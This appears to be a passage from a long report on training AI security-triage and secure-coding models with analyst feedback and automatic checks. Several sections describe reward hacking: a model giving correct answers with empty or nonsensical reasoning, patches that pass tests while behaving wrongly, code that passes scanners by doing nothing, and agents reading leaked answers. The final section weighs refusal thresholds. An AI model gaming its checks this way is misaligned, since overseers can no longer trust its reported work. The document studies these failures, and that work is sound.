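Overall accuracy is a poor measure when nearly all cases have the same answer, as is normal in a SOC. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research reporting false-positive rates close to 99%. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) also observe in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that most alerts are benign and that missed attacks can go uninvestigated.

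Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real attacks. A program that closes every alert is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99% accurate even though it misses every attack.

A tool with 98% accuracy makes 200 mistakes on the same alerts, and the figure doesn't show which kind they are.

| Tool | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Harmless alerts passed to an analyst, out of 9,900 | Accuracy |
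|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every alert | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| First tool | 100 | 200 | 98% |
| Second tool | 50 | 150 | 98% |
| Third tool | 0 | 100 | 98% |

The first tool finds every attack and cuts the number of alerts analysts have to read from 10,000 to 300. The third wastes their time and misses every attack. A vendor could truthfully advertise the same accuracy for both.

How good 98% accuracy is depends on the share of alerts that are real attacks. If 5,000 of the 10,000 alerts were real, a tool that made 200 mistakes would miss at most 4% of attacks, and 98% would be impressive. CrowdStrike's two accounts don't give this share for its own figure, and it may be much larger than in the example. There is no evidence here that Charlotte AI resembles the third tool. To check, a buyer would need both the share of real attacks that the tool closed as harmless and the share of harmless alerts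 that it passed on.

### Corrections stored as text

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which began as a tool for phishing reports, uses feedback in a way that its customers can inspect. Suppose the agent clears an email offering a shared document, and an analyst knows that it is a fake:

1. The analyst changes the verdict and writes down the reason, for example that such emails should only come from the company's one approved file-sharing provider, which the analyst names.
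2. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent, the agent rewrites the reason as a general "lesson" and shows it to the analyst.
3. The system checks that the lesson is relevant to the email and doesn't contradict earlier feedback.
4. The analyst saves the lesson in the agent's memory. When a similar email arrives, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence for its verdict.

Microsoft's product blog says the agent "learns from this input". It does in the everyday sense, much as a new colleague learns from a page of notes, but the documentation describes no reward model, no comparisons and no change to the language model's parameters.

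Notes have some advantages over training. A single correction can affect the next similar email, whereas preference training usually needs thousands of examples. The written reason also gives the agent far more information than a thumbs-down would. An administrator can read each lesson and reject bad ones, and removing the agent deletes all of its lessons. It is harder to remove one rater's influence from a trained model.

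But a lesson applies only to emails like the one that prompted it, and Microsoft warns that a vague lesson, such as "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing", may make the agent flag too many messages. Analysts can give feedback only once per alert. The agent also handles some cloud and identity alerts, such as suspected attempts to guess passwords across many accounts, but it can't yet learn from corrections to those.

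*REFINE* (2026) proposes a more systematic version of the same idea. It keeps an organisation's triage policy in a structured document called a "skill", which tells the agent how to behave, and revises it as analysts give their verdicts. The paper argues that an agent can't work out from general reasoning alone which servers matter most to a particular company or how much risk the company accepts. Because analysts have little time for feedback, the method looks for the kinds of alert on which the current skill tends to fail and directs their attention to those.

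Google has emphasised expertise that its own specialists wrote down in advance. *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that investigates alerts, judges whether they are true or false positives, and explains its verdicts, following principles from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Human judgement reaches the agent as written instructions, much as in Constitutional AI, but Google describes the agent as applying these principles during an investigation, not training on them. Google also cited customer feedback when it announced the preview, but this consisted of large American retailers saying that the agent saved them time.

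Customers' data can also reach a model's training through a separate Microsoft data-sharing setting. The privacy page for Copilot for Security, an earlier name for Security Copilot, says this setting lets Microsoft collect data from the product and have people review it. Microsoft uses the data to develop security models built on top of OpenAI's general ones. It promises not to train the underlying OpenAI models on customer data, but that promise doesn't cover the security models. A customer who wants to know whether its analysts' work trains anything has to check this setting as well as the agent's list of lessons.

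## What goes wrong when analysts' verdicts are the training signal?

CrowdStrike and Microsoft haven't published enough to show how much their triage tools gain from analysts' verdicts. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail about a research system from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Its method, learning to defer with human feedback (L2DHF), ranks alerts by urgency and learns when to ask an analyst for help. L2DHF uses reinforcement learning on analysts' verdicts, though it isn't a language model.

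### Learning when to ask

Each alert goes through up to four steps:

1. Four conventional classifiers together give the alert a priority: critical, high, medium, low or normal, where "normal" means no threat.
2. If the analyst has already judged a matching alert, the system uses that stored verdict and stops.
3. Otherwise, a small neural network either accepts the classifiers' priority or passes the alert to the analyst. It considers the priority itself and how closely the alert resembles those the analyst has judged before.
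4. The analyst's reply settles the priority, goes into the store and becomes a reward for the network.

If the analyst confirms the classifiers' priority, the network has wasted the analyst's time and receives −5. If the analyst changes the priority, the network receives 9 when the new priority is critical, 7 for high, 5 for medium, 3 for low and 1 for normal. It receives 0 for an alert it doesn't pass on.

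These numbers determine how cautious the network should be. Suppose the classifiers have either ranked an alert correctly or missed a critical attack, and the chance of a miss is p. Counting only the immediate reward, the network should pass the alert on if 9p − 5(1 − p) is positive, which means p is above 36%. If the only possible mistake is that the alert is harmless, the chance of that mistake has to be above 83%.

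Jalalvand and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it uses a fixed formula instead of a reward model, so it isn't RLHF in the strict sense.

### A simulated analyst who is always right

The researchers tested L2DHF on two public network-intrusion datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. They simulated twelve weeks in a SOC with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who could review alerts for 48 minutes of each hour. They compared L2DHF with the classifiers alone and with a fixed rule that passed on any alert on which fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed. The table gives the accuracy on critical alerts.

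| Dataset | Classifiers alone | Fixed rule | L2DHF | Critical alerts L2DHF had time to process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| CICIDS2017 | 62.4% | 60.0% | 100% | 63% |

The paper reports these gains as 13–16% on UNSW-NB15 and 60–67% on CICIDS2017. These are relative improvements, equal to 11–14 and 38–40 percentage points respectively. L2DHF's accuracy covers only the alerts it had time to process. On CICIDS2017, the other 37% of critical alerts kept the classifiers' priority, and including them lowers L2DHF's accuracy from 100% to about 86%, which is still far better than either alternative.

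The paper also reports that L2DHF's deferrals (alerts passed to the analyst) fell by 37% on UNSW-NB15, from about 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. The fixed rule deferred fewer alerts than L2DHF on that dataset. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF's deferrals stayed at about 13 an hour, compared with 16 for the fixed rule.

The researchers used the datasets' own labels in place of a human analyst's replies, so the simulated analyst never made a mistake and worked around the clock for twelve weeks. Every alert that L2DHF passed on therefore came back with the right priority, which accounts for much of L2DHF's accuracy. The experiment shows that the network can learn which alerts deserve an expert's time if the expert is always right, but not what it would learn from real people.

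Jalalvand and colleagues had a practical reason to use labels in place of analysts. At an average of 14 deferrals an hour, a real analyst would have had to give about 28,000 verdicts on UNSW-NB15 alone. They knew of only one earlier study that applied RLHF to ranking alerts, and it had also used labels.

A real analyst's mistake could harm both the network and the store. Suppose the classifiers mark a critical attack as normal, and the network passes it on to a tired analyst, who agrees with the classifiers. The network receives a reward of −5 instead of 9, so it becomes less likely to pass on similar attacks. The store then marks every matching alert as normal, and the system has no way to revise the entry.

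### What real analysts have tried

*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that is more like an analyst's apprentice. The language model helps analysts investigate alerts, and the SOC records their conversations. A researcher who works alongside the analysts takes notes on what the conversations leave out. The developers then use both records to improve the model through better prompts, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or a searchable library of documents. The RLHF step is close to RLHF in the strict sense because a person ranks several of the model's outputs, but that person is the researcher, not an analyst.

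Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2025) first published the proposal without testing any of it. The 2026 version adds a trial on ten real tickets from a university SOC, using an open model with about 20 billion parameters. The model found relevant threat intelligence for eight of the tickets. In the failed cases, it sometimes invented IP addresses or domain names and then looked them up, which produced incorrect reports. The prototype doesn't learn from analysts' corrections, so the central part of the proposal is still untested.

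Field studies have tested other tools with working analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university SOC, where two researchers worked as analysts and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. In the last four months, other experienced analysts used it on live tickets and rewrote its standing instructions to suit their habits. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket, though the comparison relies on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. The researchers could not run a controlled experiment without disrupting the SOC.

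For *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (2026), Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues spent six months in a corporate SOC and built several tools with its analysts. A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing commands, and 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations.

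These studies show that analysts will use AI tools that fit their work. But the university and corporate projects adapted their tools through prompts and documents, without training a model on analysts' verdicts. So the evidence for the problems below comes mostly from how SOCs work, rather than from failures of systems trained on verdicts.

### Tired analysts and inconsistent verdicts

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC workers at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. They cite earlier research that found that floods of false alarms overload analysts and make them more likely to overlook real threats. If so, the mistakes in their verdicts will cluster in busy periods, and many will be attacks that analysts closed as harmless. A model trained on those verdicts may learn to close the same attacks.

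Security analysts can disagree for the same reasons as other raters, and also because they may know different things. An analyst who has heard about tonight's server maintenance will close an alert that a colleague who hasn't would escalate. Even when analysts agree, they may reach the same verdict in different ways. Banstola and colleagues saw some analysts check every outside address first, while others began by identifying the affected machine. A model trained to imitate whole investigations would receive conflicting examples.

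Jalalvand and colleagues suggest having several analysts review an alert before the system stores the verdict, or having experts regularly audit the stored verdicts. If two analysts each miss 10% of attacks independently, both will miss only 1%. The benefit is smaller if both are at the end of a long shift or lack the same piece of information. Reviewing everything twice would double the work, so a SOC might reserve second reviews for verdicts that would close many later alerts automatically.

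### Attacks that nobody reviews

Even a careful analyst can correct only the alerts that reach a person. If a tool receives 10,000 alerts in a week, closes 9,000 as harmless and passes 1,000 to analysts, the analysts can judge all 1,000 correctly and still not correct any mistakes among the 9,000.

| | Alerts | Real attacks | Attacks on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to analysts | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
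| Closed by the tool | 9,000 | 40 | 0 |

The tool caught 60 of 100 attacks and closed the alerts for the other 40. Analysts never reviewed those 40, so the tool appears to have caught every known attack. Retraining on the reviewed alerts won't teach the tool about the attacks it missed, because they aren't in that data. Treating every closed alert as harmless is worse, since it adds the 40 attacks to the training data with the wrong label. Statisticians call the lack of labels for unreviewed cases the selective labels problem.

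The remedy is to have analysts review a random sample of the alerts the tool closed. If they review 5%, or 450 alerts, they will find an average of two of the 40 missed attacks. Each sampled alert represents 20 closed ones, so two attacks in the sample suggest about 40 in total. In training, each sampled alert should count 20 times as much as one the tool passed on.

One week's sample isn't very reliable, because there is about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that it contains none of the missed attacks. With four weekly samples, the chance of finding none falls below 0.1%. At five minutes per alert, each sample takes 37.5 hours, roughly one analyst's working week. That is a lot of analyst time, but without the samples the SOC can't tell a tool that catches every attack from one that misses 40%.

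L2DHF's reward has this problem, because an alert that the network doesn't pass on earns 0 whether or not it is an attack. Random exploration helps a little. The network made 75% of its decisions at random at the start and about 7% by the end, so the analyst still saw some alerts that the network would otherwise have accepted.

On UNSW-NB15, however, the researchers excluded from this stage every alert that the classifiers had marked as normal. The labels in the data showed that this did no harm, because the classifiers were always right about normal alerts. A real SOC would have no such labels. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest doing the same on CICIDS2017 to save the analyst's time. Yet in one comparison on that dataset, the classifiers marked 21 critical alerts as normal. Under the proposed change, none of the 21 would have reached the analyst.

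### When the truth takes months to emerge

An analyst can settle an alert only if they can tell what happened, and a skilled intruder tries to prevent that. Albanese and colleagues report that Russian intelligence got into the systems of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, in July 2015. The FBI contacted the DNC's IT contractor that September, but the contractor didn't discover unusual activity on the network until 28 April 2016, about nine months after the break-in.

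If an analyst marks an early sign of such an intrusion as harmless, the wrong verdict could stay in the training data for most of a year. L2DHF's simulation could not reproduce this problem, because it lasted only twelve weeks and always provided the correct answer immediately.

A SOC can treat each verdict as provisional and store the evidence behind it. When investigators later uncover an intrusion, they can trace it back through earlier alerts from the same machines and accounts, correct the labels and retrain the model. This works only for intrusions that somebody discovers. A SOC could also wait several months before training on any verdict, but the model's training data would not include recent attacks.

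### Analysts who copy the tool

In the university SOC, analysts reused the assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of the cases where they consulted it. Banstola and colleagues reasonably count this as a success. To let analysts check its evidence, the assistant presented it in the same form as a manual investigation, and later included screenshots. But a closing report that repeats the assistant's text doesn't show whether the analyst checked the evidence or just pasted the text.

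If analysts' verdicts become training data, it matters whether the analysts investigated each alert or just accepted the tool's verdict. Suppose a tool judges 1,000 alerts and gets 50 wrong. Analysts investigate one alert in five properly and accept the tool's verdict on the rest. They correct 10 of its mistakes and confirm the other 40. In the record, analysts agreed with the tool 99% of the time, although it was right only 95% of the time. Retraining on that record would teach the tool that the 40 mistakes they confirmed were correct. For the same reason, an agreement rate such as the one CrowdStrike advertises for Charlotte AI is much stronger evidence of accuracy if the analysts decided before they saw the tool's verdict.

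Thurner and colleagues found that as practitioners hand more work to language models, their concern shifts from false alarms to attacks that people miss because they trust the model. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports an experiment in which people looked for phishing emails and network intrusions with and without a language model. It also warns that a model with poorly calibrated confidence can lead people to rely on it too much.

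The most direct remedy is to hide the tool's verdict on a random sample of alerts until the analyst has decided. Those independent verdicts give a fair measure of accuracy and should get more weight in training. Analysts lose the tool's help on the sampled alerts, which adds some work for the SOC. Adding explanations to the tool's output may not be enough. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed tool that explained its decisions but was rarely used and didn't make analysts more accurate.

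### Verdicts that go out of date

A correct verdict can also become wrong, because attackers change their methods and companies change what counts as normal. A large nightly file transfer to a supplier may be harmless during the contract but suspicious a month after it ends. A system that applies the original verdict to every matching alert will keep closing alerts about the transfer after the contract ends.

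L2DHF's simulation provides little evidence about this problem because it drew its alerts from a fixed dataset and never retrained the classifiers. For longer use, Jalalvand and colleagues propose regularly retraining them on the stored verdicts and then deleting the older entries. They also warn that a retrained model can still fail on attacks unlike those in its training data, so regular retraining may give a SOC false confidence.

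The test data should also come from a later period than the training data. A developer who trains on January to June and tests on July gets some idea of how the model handles change. Mixing all seven months before splitting them would let the model learn from July's attacks before the test.

Deleting old verdicts conflicts with waiting to see whether verdicts were right, because the newest verdicts are the least certain and the oldest are the most likely to be out of date. One compromise is to keep confirmed intrusions for years but let routine "harmless" verdicts expire unless an analyst renews them.

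### Confidential details in the feedback

Security tickets name employees, machines and weaknesses that the organisation may not have fixed yet. A language model trained on them could repeat those details to the wrong person. Banstola and colleagues avoided sending such data outside by running their assistant on a computer inside the SOC. Albanese and colleagues also plan to use local models and to remove sensitive information before training.

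Both precautions have drawbacks. Local hardware limits the size of the model, and removing details can remove the reason for a verdict. If an analyst escalated an alert because the account belonged to a payroll administrator, replacing the person's name with "User A" hides that reason, whereas "Payroll administrator 1" keeps it without revealing the name.

Withholding the data altogether also makes tools less useful. In the corporate SOC that Hahn and colleagues studied, the security vendor's AI tool for writing log searches was less helpful because the vendor wasn't allowed to see some of the data involved in the alerts. The researchers built an internal version that could draw on the company's own documents.

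### Protecting the feedback itself

Corrupted feedback can corrupt the model trained on it. Thurner and colleagues did not include deliberate tampering with training data among the risks they presented, but their interviewees kept raising it.

Most of the defences are ordinary record-keeping and access control. A SOC can limit who may submit verdicts for training, record who gave each one, and cap the influence of any single account. Albanese and colleagues plan to have the researcher in the SOC review every conversation, at least at first, and filter out factual errors and misleading reasoning before the model learns from it. Before installing a retrained model, the SOC can test it on a fixed set of alerts whose answers experts have confirmed and which nobody can change through the feedback system. If the new model misses attacks the old one caught, the SOC can keep the old one and check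 recent verdicts for the cause.

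## When can a machine check replace the human judge in security tasks?

Using a program to decide whether an answer is right avoids some of the problems with analysts' verdicts. Fatigue doesn't affect the program's grading, and grading a million responses costs little. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a program in place of RLHF's reward model, and it suits many security tasks.

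When a model names the CWE behind a CVE from its description, a program can compare its answer with the one already listed in the catalogue. When a model writes a patch, a program can run the repaired software and test whether the flaw still triggers and everything else still works. For an old alert, a program can compare the model's verdict with the analyst's decision, which the SOC has on record.

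In each case, a person still set the standard by assigning the CWE, writing the tests or closing the alert, and the program repeats that decision, including any mistake in it. The program can also be stricter than an expert. If the recorded answer is CWE-89 (SQL injection), a model that answers CWE-74, the broader category of injection flaws, fails just as it would if it had named an unrelated category.

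### Cisco's reasoning model

In January 2026, Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It starts from the same pretrained security model as Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two training stages, the second of which uses program checks instead of the DPO used for Instruct.

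The first was SFT on about two million synthetic examples, which the team generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security made up more than a quarter of them, and mathematics and coding about a third. Each example contained reasoning between a pair of tags, followed by the answer.

The second stage used GRPO to train the model on security tasks, mathematics and instructions that a program could check. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and each response passed or failed. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 kept the policy close to the SFT model.

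The table compares the model before and after the second stage, in percentages.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM (matching flaws to weakness types) | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| CWE-Prediction (the same task, with recent flaws) | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| CTIBench-ATE (naming attack techniques) | 39.4 | 49.1 |
| CTIBench-MCQA (multiple choice) | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| SecBench (security knowledge) | 72.6 | 72.5 |
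| CTI-Reasoning (multi-step security questions) | 44.0 | 41.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 71.0 | 83.7 |

The model's 75.3% on CTIBench-RCM was the highest score of any model Cisco tested, ahead of GPT-5's 72.8%. On the multiple-choice test, it matched Llama 3.3 70B, which is about nine times its size, but scored far below GPT-5's 81.9%.

The CWE-Prediction result is the best evidence that reinforcement learning helped, because the test's 3,000 questions cover flaws so recent that the model is unlikely to have seen them. The score on CTIBench-ATE rose more, but that test has only 60 questions. Scores on knowledge tests barely changed, as one would expect, because a pass-or-fail reward can make a right answer more likely but can't supply a fact the model never produces.

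Yang and colleagues say the second stage helped most on tasks that need extended reasoning. But the score on their own test of multi-step security reasoning fell by 2.9 points, which is about six of its 200 questions and may be due to chance. Better instruction-following explains some of the other gains. On HotpotQA, a general question-answering test, the score rose from 9.6% to 54.8%, and the researchers think the SFT model had scored low mainly because it didn't follow the instructions.

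The gain on CTIBench-RCM may have a similar cause. Suryanto and colleagues found that Cisco's pretrained model scored 75.4% on it before any chat training, almost the same as the reasoning model's score. The two teams tested differently, so the match could be a coincidence, but reinforcement learning may mostly have recovered accuracy lost during fine-tuning.

### Right answers with empty reasoning

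When the team first ran GRPO, the model learned to give correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning. It might write only "No" between the reasoning tags for every prompt, or leave the tags out.

The reward allowed this because the program checked only the final answer, so a single word could earn as much as a careful analysis. Yang and colleagues add that the original version of GRPO favours short responses when rewards are equal, because it gives each token more weight in a short response than in a long one. When all tokens were weighted equally instead, long stretches of gibberish dominated the training on tasks where the model was weak.

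The team added a format penalty, which uses a second program to check that the tags are present and that the text between them is neither very short nor repetitive. This stops the crudest version of the trick, but an irrelevant paragraph of reasonable length would still pass.

The report calls the resulting reasoning "meaningful" but doesn't measure whether it supports the answers. This is a serious gap because Cisco presents the reasoning as something analysts can audit. The episode also suggests that the model could answer many of these questions without writing any reasoning. If so, the text it now writes may have little to do with how it reaches the answer.

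### Learning from recorded detections

Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at CrowdStrike tried to make a model's reasoning useful as well as its verdict. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model to label detections from Windows computers as malicious or benign. They had 388,336 human-labelled detections for training and tested the model on 42,686 from a later week. It isn't clear whether CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI uses this method.

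The training had four stages:

1. An automatic search looked for the instructions that made the untrained model most accurate.
2. The model wrote reasoning for each detection, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the recorded label. Where it kept failing, they gave it the label and asked for an explanation, then discarded explanations that merely pointed out that the answer had been provided.
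3. GRPO gave a reward of 1 when the response had the right format and the label matched the analyst's, and 0 otherwise.
4. A second copy of the model learned to read the detection, the reasoning and the label, and to estimate the chance that the label was right.

The fourth stage was necessary because the model's confidence had become useless. Once its reasoning ends with "the detection is malicious", the next word is almost certain to be "malicious", even if that conclusion is wrong.

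In the first stage, a search that rewarded only accuracy found instructions that scored about 87.5%. But they were brittle lists of cut-offs, such as calling a detection benign whenever the file was common enough, and the resulting reasoning didn't help analysts. So the researchers had another model score each set of instructions on five qualities, such as whether it drew on several kinds of evidence, and multiplied the accuracy by the lowest score. If the cut-off rules had a lowest score of 0.2, their total would be 0.175, while instructions with 72% accuracy and a lowest score of 0.8 would get 0.576. The new search settled on instructions with 72.0% accuracy. Self-training and GRPO then brought accuracy on later checks back up to 87.7%.

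On the test week, accuracy was 82.6%, up from 66.1% with the instructions alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on a sample of the same detections, but it had not been trained on this SOC's labels.

When a tool closes detections automatically, its overall accuracy matters less than how often its confident verdicts are right. The SOC's analysts said they would allow automatic closing if 98% of the detections the tool closed were benign. The researchers chose a cut-off that met this target on earlier data, then applied it to the test week. The table compares their system with a model trained to output only a label.

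| System | Benign share of closed detections, earlier data | Benign share of closed detections, test week | Benign detections closed, test week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, strict cut-off | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Label only, looser cut-off | 95.7% | 89.2% | 75.6% |
| Reasoning, strict cut-off | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |

The paper's main claim is that reasoning raised the share of benign detections the system could close from 21.8% to 64.8%. But 92 of every 1,000 detections it closed were malicious, while the analysts' target allowed only 20. The label-only model met the target, with 17. With the looser cut-off, the label-only model made mistakes at nearly the same rate as the reasoning system and closed more detections. The evidence for reasoning is better on malicious detections, where the reasoning system flagged 53.0% with 98.9% precision, compared with 45.7% and 98.1% for the label-only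 model.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the detections between periods, and recommend regular recalibration. If the system had gone live with that cut-off, its error rate would have been more than four times what the analysts had agreed to.

### The reward sets the price of each mistake

Even when a label can be checked, the developer still has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, shows how easily this decision goes wrong. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model on alerts from a simulator that recorded which ones were attacks. The reward was +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, +0.5 for sending an attack to a person and 0 for sending a false alarm to a person, plus some points for citing the right evidence.

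Suppose the chance that an alert is an attack is p. Closing the alert scores (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, and sending it to a person scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%, a rule few security teams would knowingly accept.

After supervised training alone, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts for attack types it had never seen. After GRPO, that rate was between 43% and 86% across six runs. A second round of supervised training instead of GRPO cut it to 13%. In one run where training had covered every attack type in the test, GRPO reduced wrongful closures from 26.9% to 15.6%.

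Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 did not consistently reduce wrongful closures. The rates were 43% and 70% in two runs, against 57% and 68% before, although the change should lower the break-even point to about 15%. Part of the reason is that this version of GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. If two of five responses close an attack and three send it on, each of the two closures gets an advantage of −1.22 whether the penalty is 1 or 5.

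Canale treats the 40% rule as a likely but unproven explanation. Few examples contributed to training because most groups of responses had identical rewards, and all the runs took place in a simulator. The arithmetic of the reward holds regardless, and anyone designing a reward can work it out before training starts.

### Code that is safe because it does nothing

In secure programming, software can already scan code for known weaknesses, but a program that does nothing will also pass the scan. In a small pilot reported in *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali, 2026), the scanner found no problems in any of the trained model's output, but only 5% of that output passed even one functional test.

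In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) decide against using scanners as rewards because scanners recognise only certain weaknesses and languages, they are too slow for the thousands of programs each training step produces, and many need code that compiles. The researchers instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to look for one specified CWE in each program. This reward model learned from recorded vulnerabilities rather than preferences, so the method sits between RLHF and a true program check.

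They also wanted the new code to do what the old code did, but had no tests for their 24,000 prompts. As a substitute, they compared each program's length and structure with what the model would have written before training. The reward is

format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Format is worth 1 and security 2. Length scores 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and as low as −2 otherwise. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1.

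| Program | Format and security only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original code with its flaw | 1 | 2 |
| Empty program | 3 | −3 |
| Repaired code, 10% longer, similarity 0.8 | 3 | 7.6 |

If the reward included only the format and security terms, deleting all the code would score as high as repairing the flaw. Adding the length term is enough to rank the empty program last, and the final term widens the gap.

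For a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the share of secure programs rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the score for how well the programs worked fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined score, which credits security only to the extent that the code works, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. The paper's figure of about 10% for this improvement is relative. Two earlier methods did much worse, cutting the combined score to about 20%, because they made programs secure partly by breaking them.

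In tests, the reward model caught 81% of vulnerable programs, and about 41% of its alarms were false. Because the reward model misses some flaws, the policy could learn to write those flaws, which is ordinary over-optimisation of a learned reward.

### Tests that accept the wrong patch

Running tests is a more reliable check than comparing structure, but tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a dataset that developers had used to train a coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. A security patch with this flaw could block the one malicious input in the test but let a slight variation through.

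An agent may also find the answer instead of working it out, for example by reading the project's later history. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that removing leaked answers in advance reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because some shortcuts depend on where the agent chooses to look. It proposes monitoring what the agent reads during training and correcting the reward when a success depended on a shortcut.

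Good environments are therefore valuable, and companies have begun to sell them. In May 2026, Bugcrowd (2026), a company known for paying outside researchers to find flaws, announced hundreds of thousands of training environments built from real vulnerabilities in open-source software. Models practise finding flaws, showing that the flaws can be exploited, and repairing them, with automatic scoring at each step. The company says no security researchers take part in the training.

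Real flaws should make better practice than invented ones, and a crash is strong evidence of a bug. But in its announcement, Bugcrowd says that "leading LLM providers" already use the product without naming them, giving any results, or saying how often its graders accept a wrong answer.

### What no program can check

A program can check whether an incident report lists every affected machine, but not whether a hospital manager who reads it will understand what to do. Rubrics and judge models can help assess clarity, but they replace the human judge with another judge instead of removing the need for one.

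When the decision is whether to accept a risk, a program has no recorded answer to check against, because two competent security chiefs could reasonably choose differently. Suppose a flaw affects the computer that runs a production line, and installing the patch would stop the line for a day. A program can calculate a severity score and test the patch. But whether to wait for next month's planned shutdown depends on what the stoppage would cost, what else protects the machine and who is responsible for the result.

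Whether a response is proportionate depends on similar judgements. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment acted on attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. But it contained only 17 attacks, while the person contained 32, and two of its 16 actions a day affected harmless activity. A program can measure all of this, but somebody still has to decide how many employees it is acceptable to lock out for each attack stopped early.

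Mayoral-Vilches argues that a reward function alone leaves out operators' real goals, the limits they work within and the corrections they make. His company collects that kind of data, so it stands to gain from the argument, but the examples above support his claim.

### Combining checks with human judgement

General-purpose models usually go through RLHF and training with program checks in separate stages. Tülu 3's training ended with the program checks, while Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, according to Mayoral-Vilches, finished with RLHF.

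A model can also pick up preferences indirectly, by training on another model's outputs. Cisco's reasoning model had no preference stage, yet it scored 62.6% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model picks the better answer, compared with 33.1% for Cisco's DPO-trained model. The reasoning model had already reached 56.3% after SFT on examples made with Gemini, so it probably learned much of its style from Gemini, which had been through preference training.

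Another approach runs the machine check first and passes only the successful responses to a second judge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a coding agent's patch first had to pass its tests in a separate environment. A judge model then read the patches that passed, and any that it classed as a successful hack got no reward. The same order would suit security reports. A program would check the verdict, and a reward model trained on analysts' comparisons would then score only the correct responses for clarity. If the two scores were added instead, with clarity worth up to 2 points and a correct verdict worth 1, a clear but wrong report could score 1.8 while a correct but unclear one scored 1.4.

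None of the security systems above includes such a reward model. They use human judgement either before training, as labels, or afterwards, as limits on what the model may do. In Canale's recommended system, the clearest example of such limits, fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only when its output gives a confidence of at least 90%.

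In three simulated environments, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and the rules guaranteed that 102 of those would reach an analyst. Gemini 4 judged the remaining alerts, which cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It didn't hide any of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict from the analyst, but it did hide four attacks in three new environments.

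## How are models taught which security requests to refuse and when to stop?

An administrator may ask a model for a working exploit to check that a new server patch works, and an intruder looking for unpatched servers may ask for the same exploit in the same words. Unless the model has other information about who is asking, it has to treat both requests alike.

Developers teach refusal largely through RLHF and AI feedback. Raters, or a judge model applying written principles, compare a refusal with a helpful answer to a risky request, and training favours the one they prefer. A small β can turn raters' mild preference for refusal into near-certain refusal by the model. If 70% of raters prefer the refusal and β is 0.1, training would raise the model's refusal rate from 1% to 98%.

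That may still be the right policy. Suppose answering is worth 1 point if the sender is a defender and costs 9 points if the sender is an attacker. If a share q of senders are attackers, the average value of answering is

(1 − q) − 9q = 1 − 10q

Refusing scores 0, so the model should refuse once attackers make up more than 10% of senders. At 20%, four out of five people the model turns away are defenders, and refusing is still better. If a more capable model could do 99 points of damage, the threshold would fall to 1%. Changing how readily the model refuses only trades one kind of mistake for the other. Reducing both requires better information about the sender or the task.

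### How often models turn defenders away

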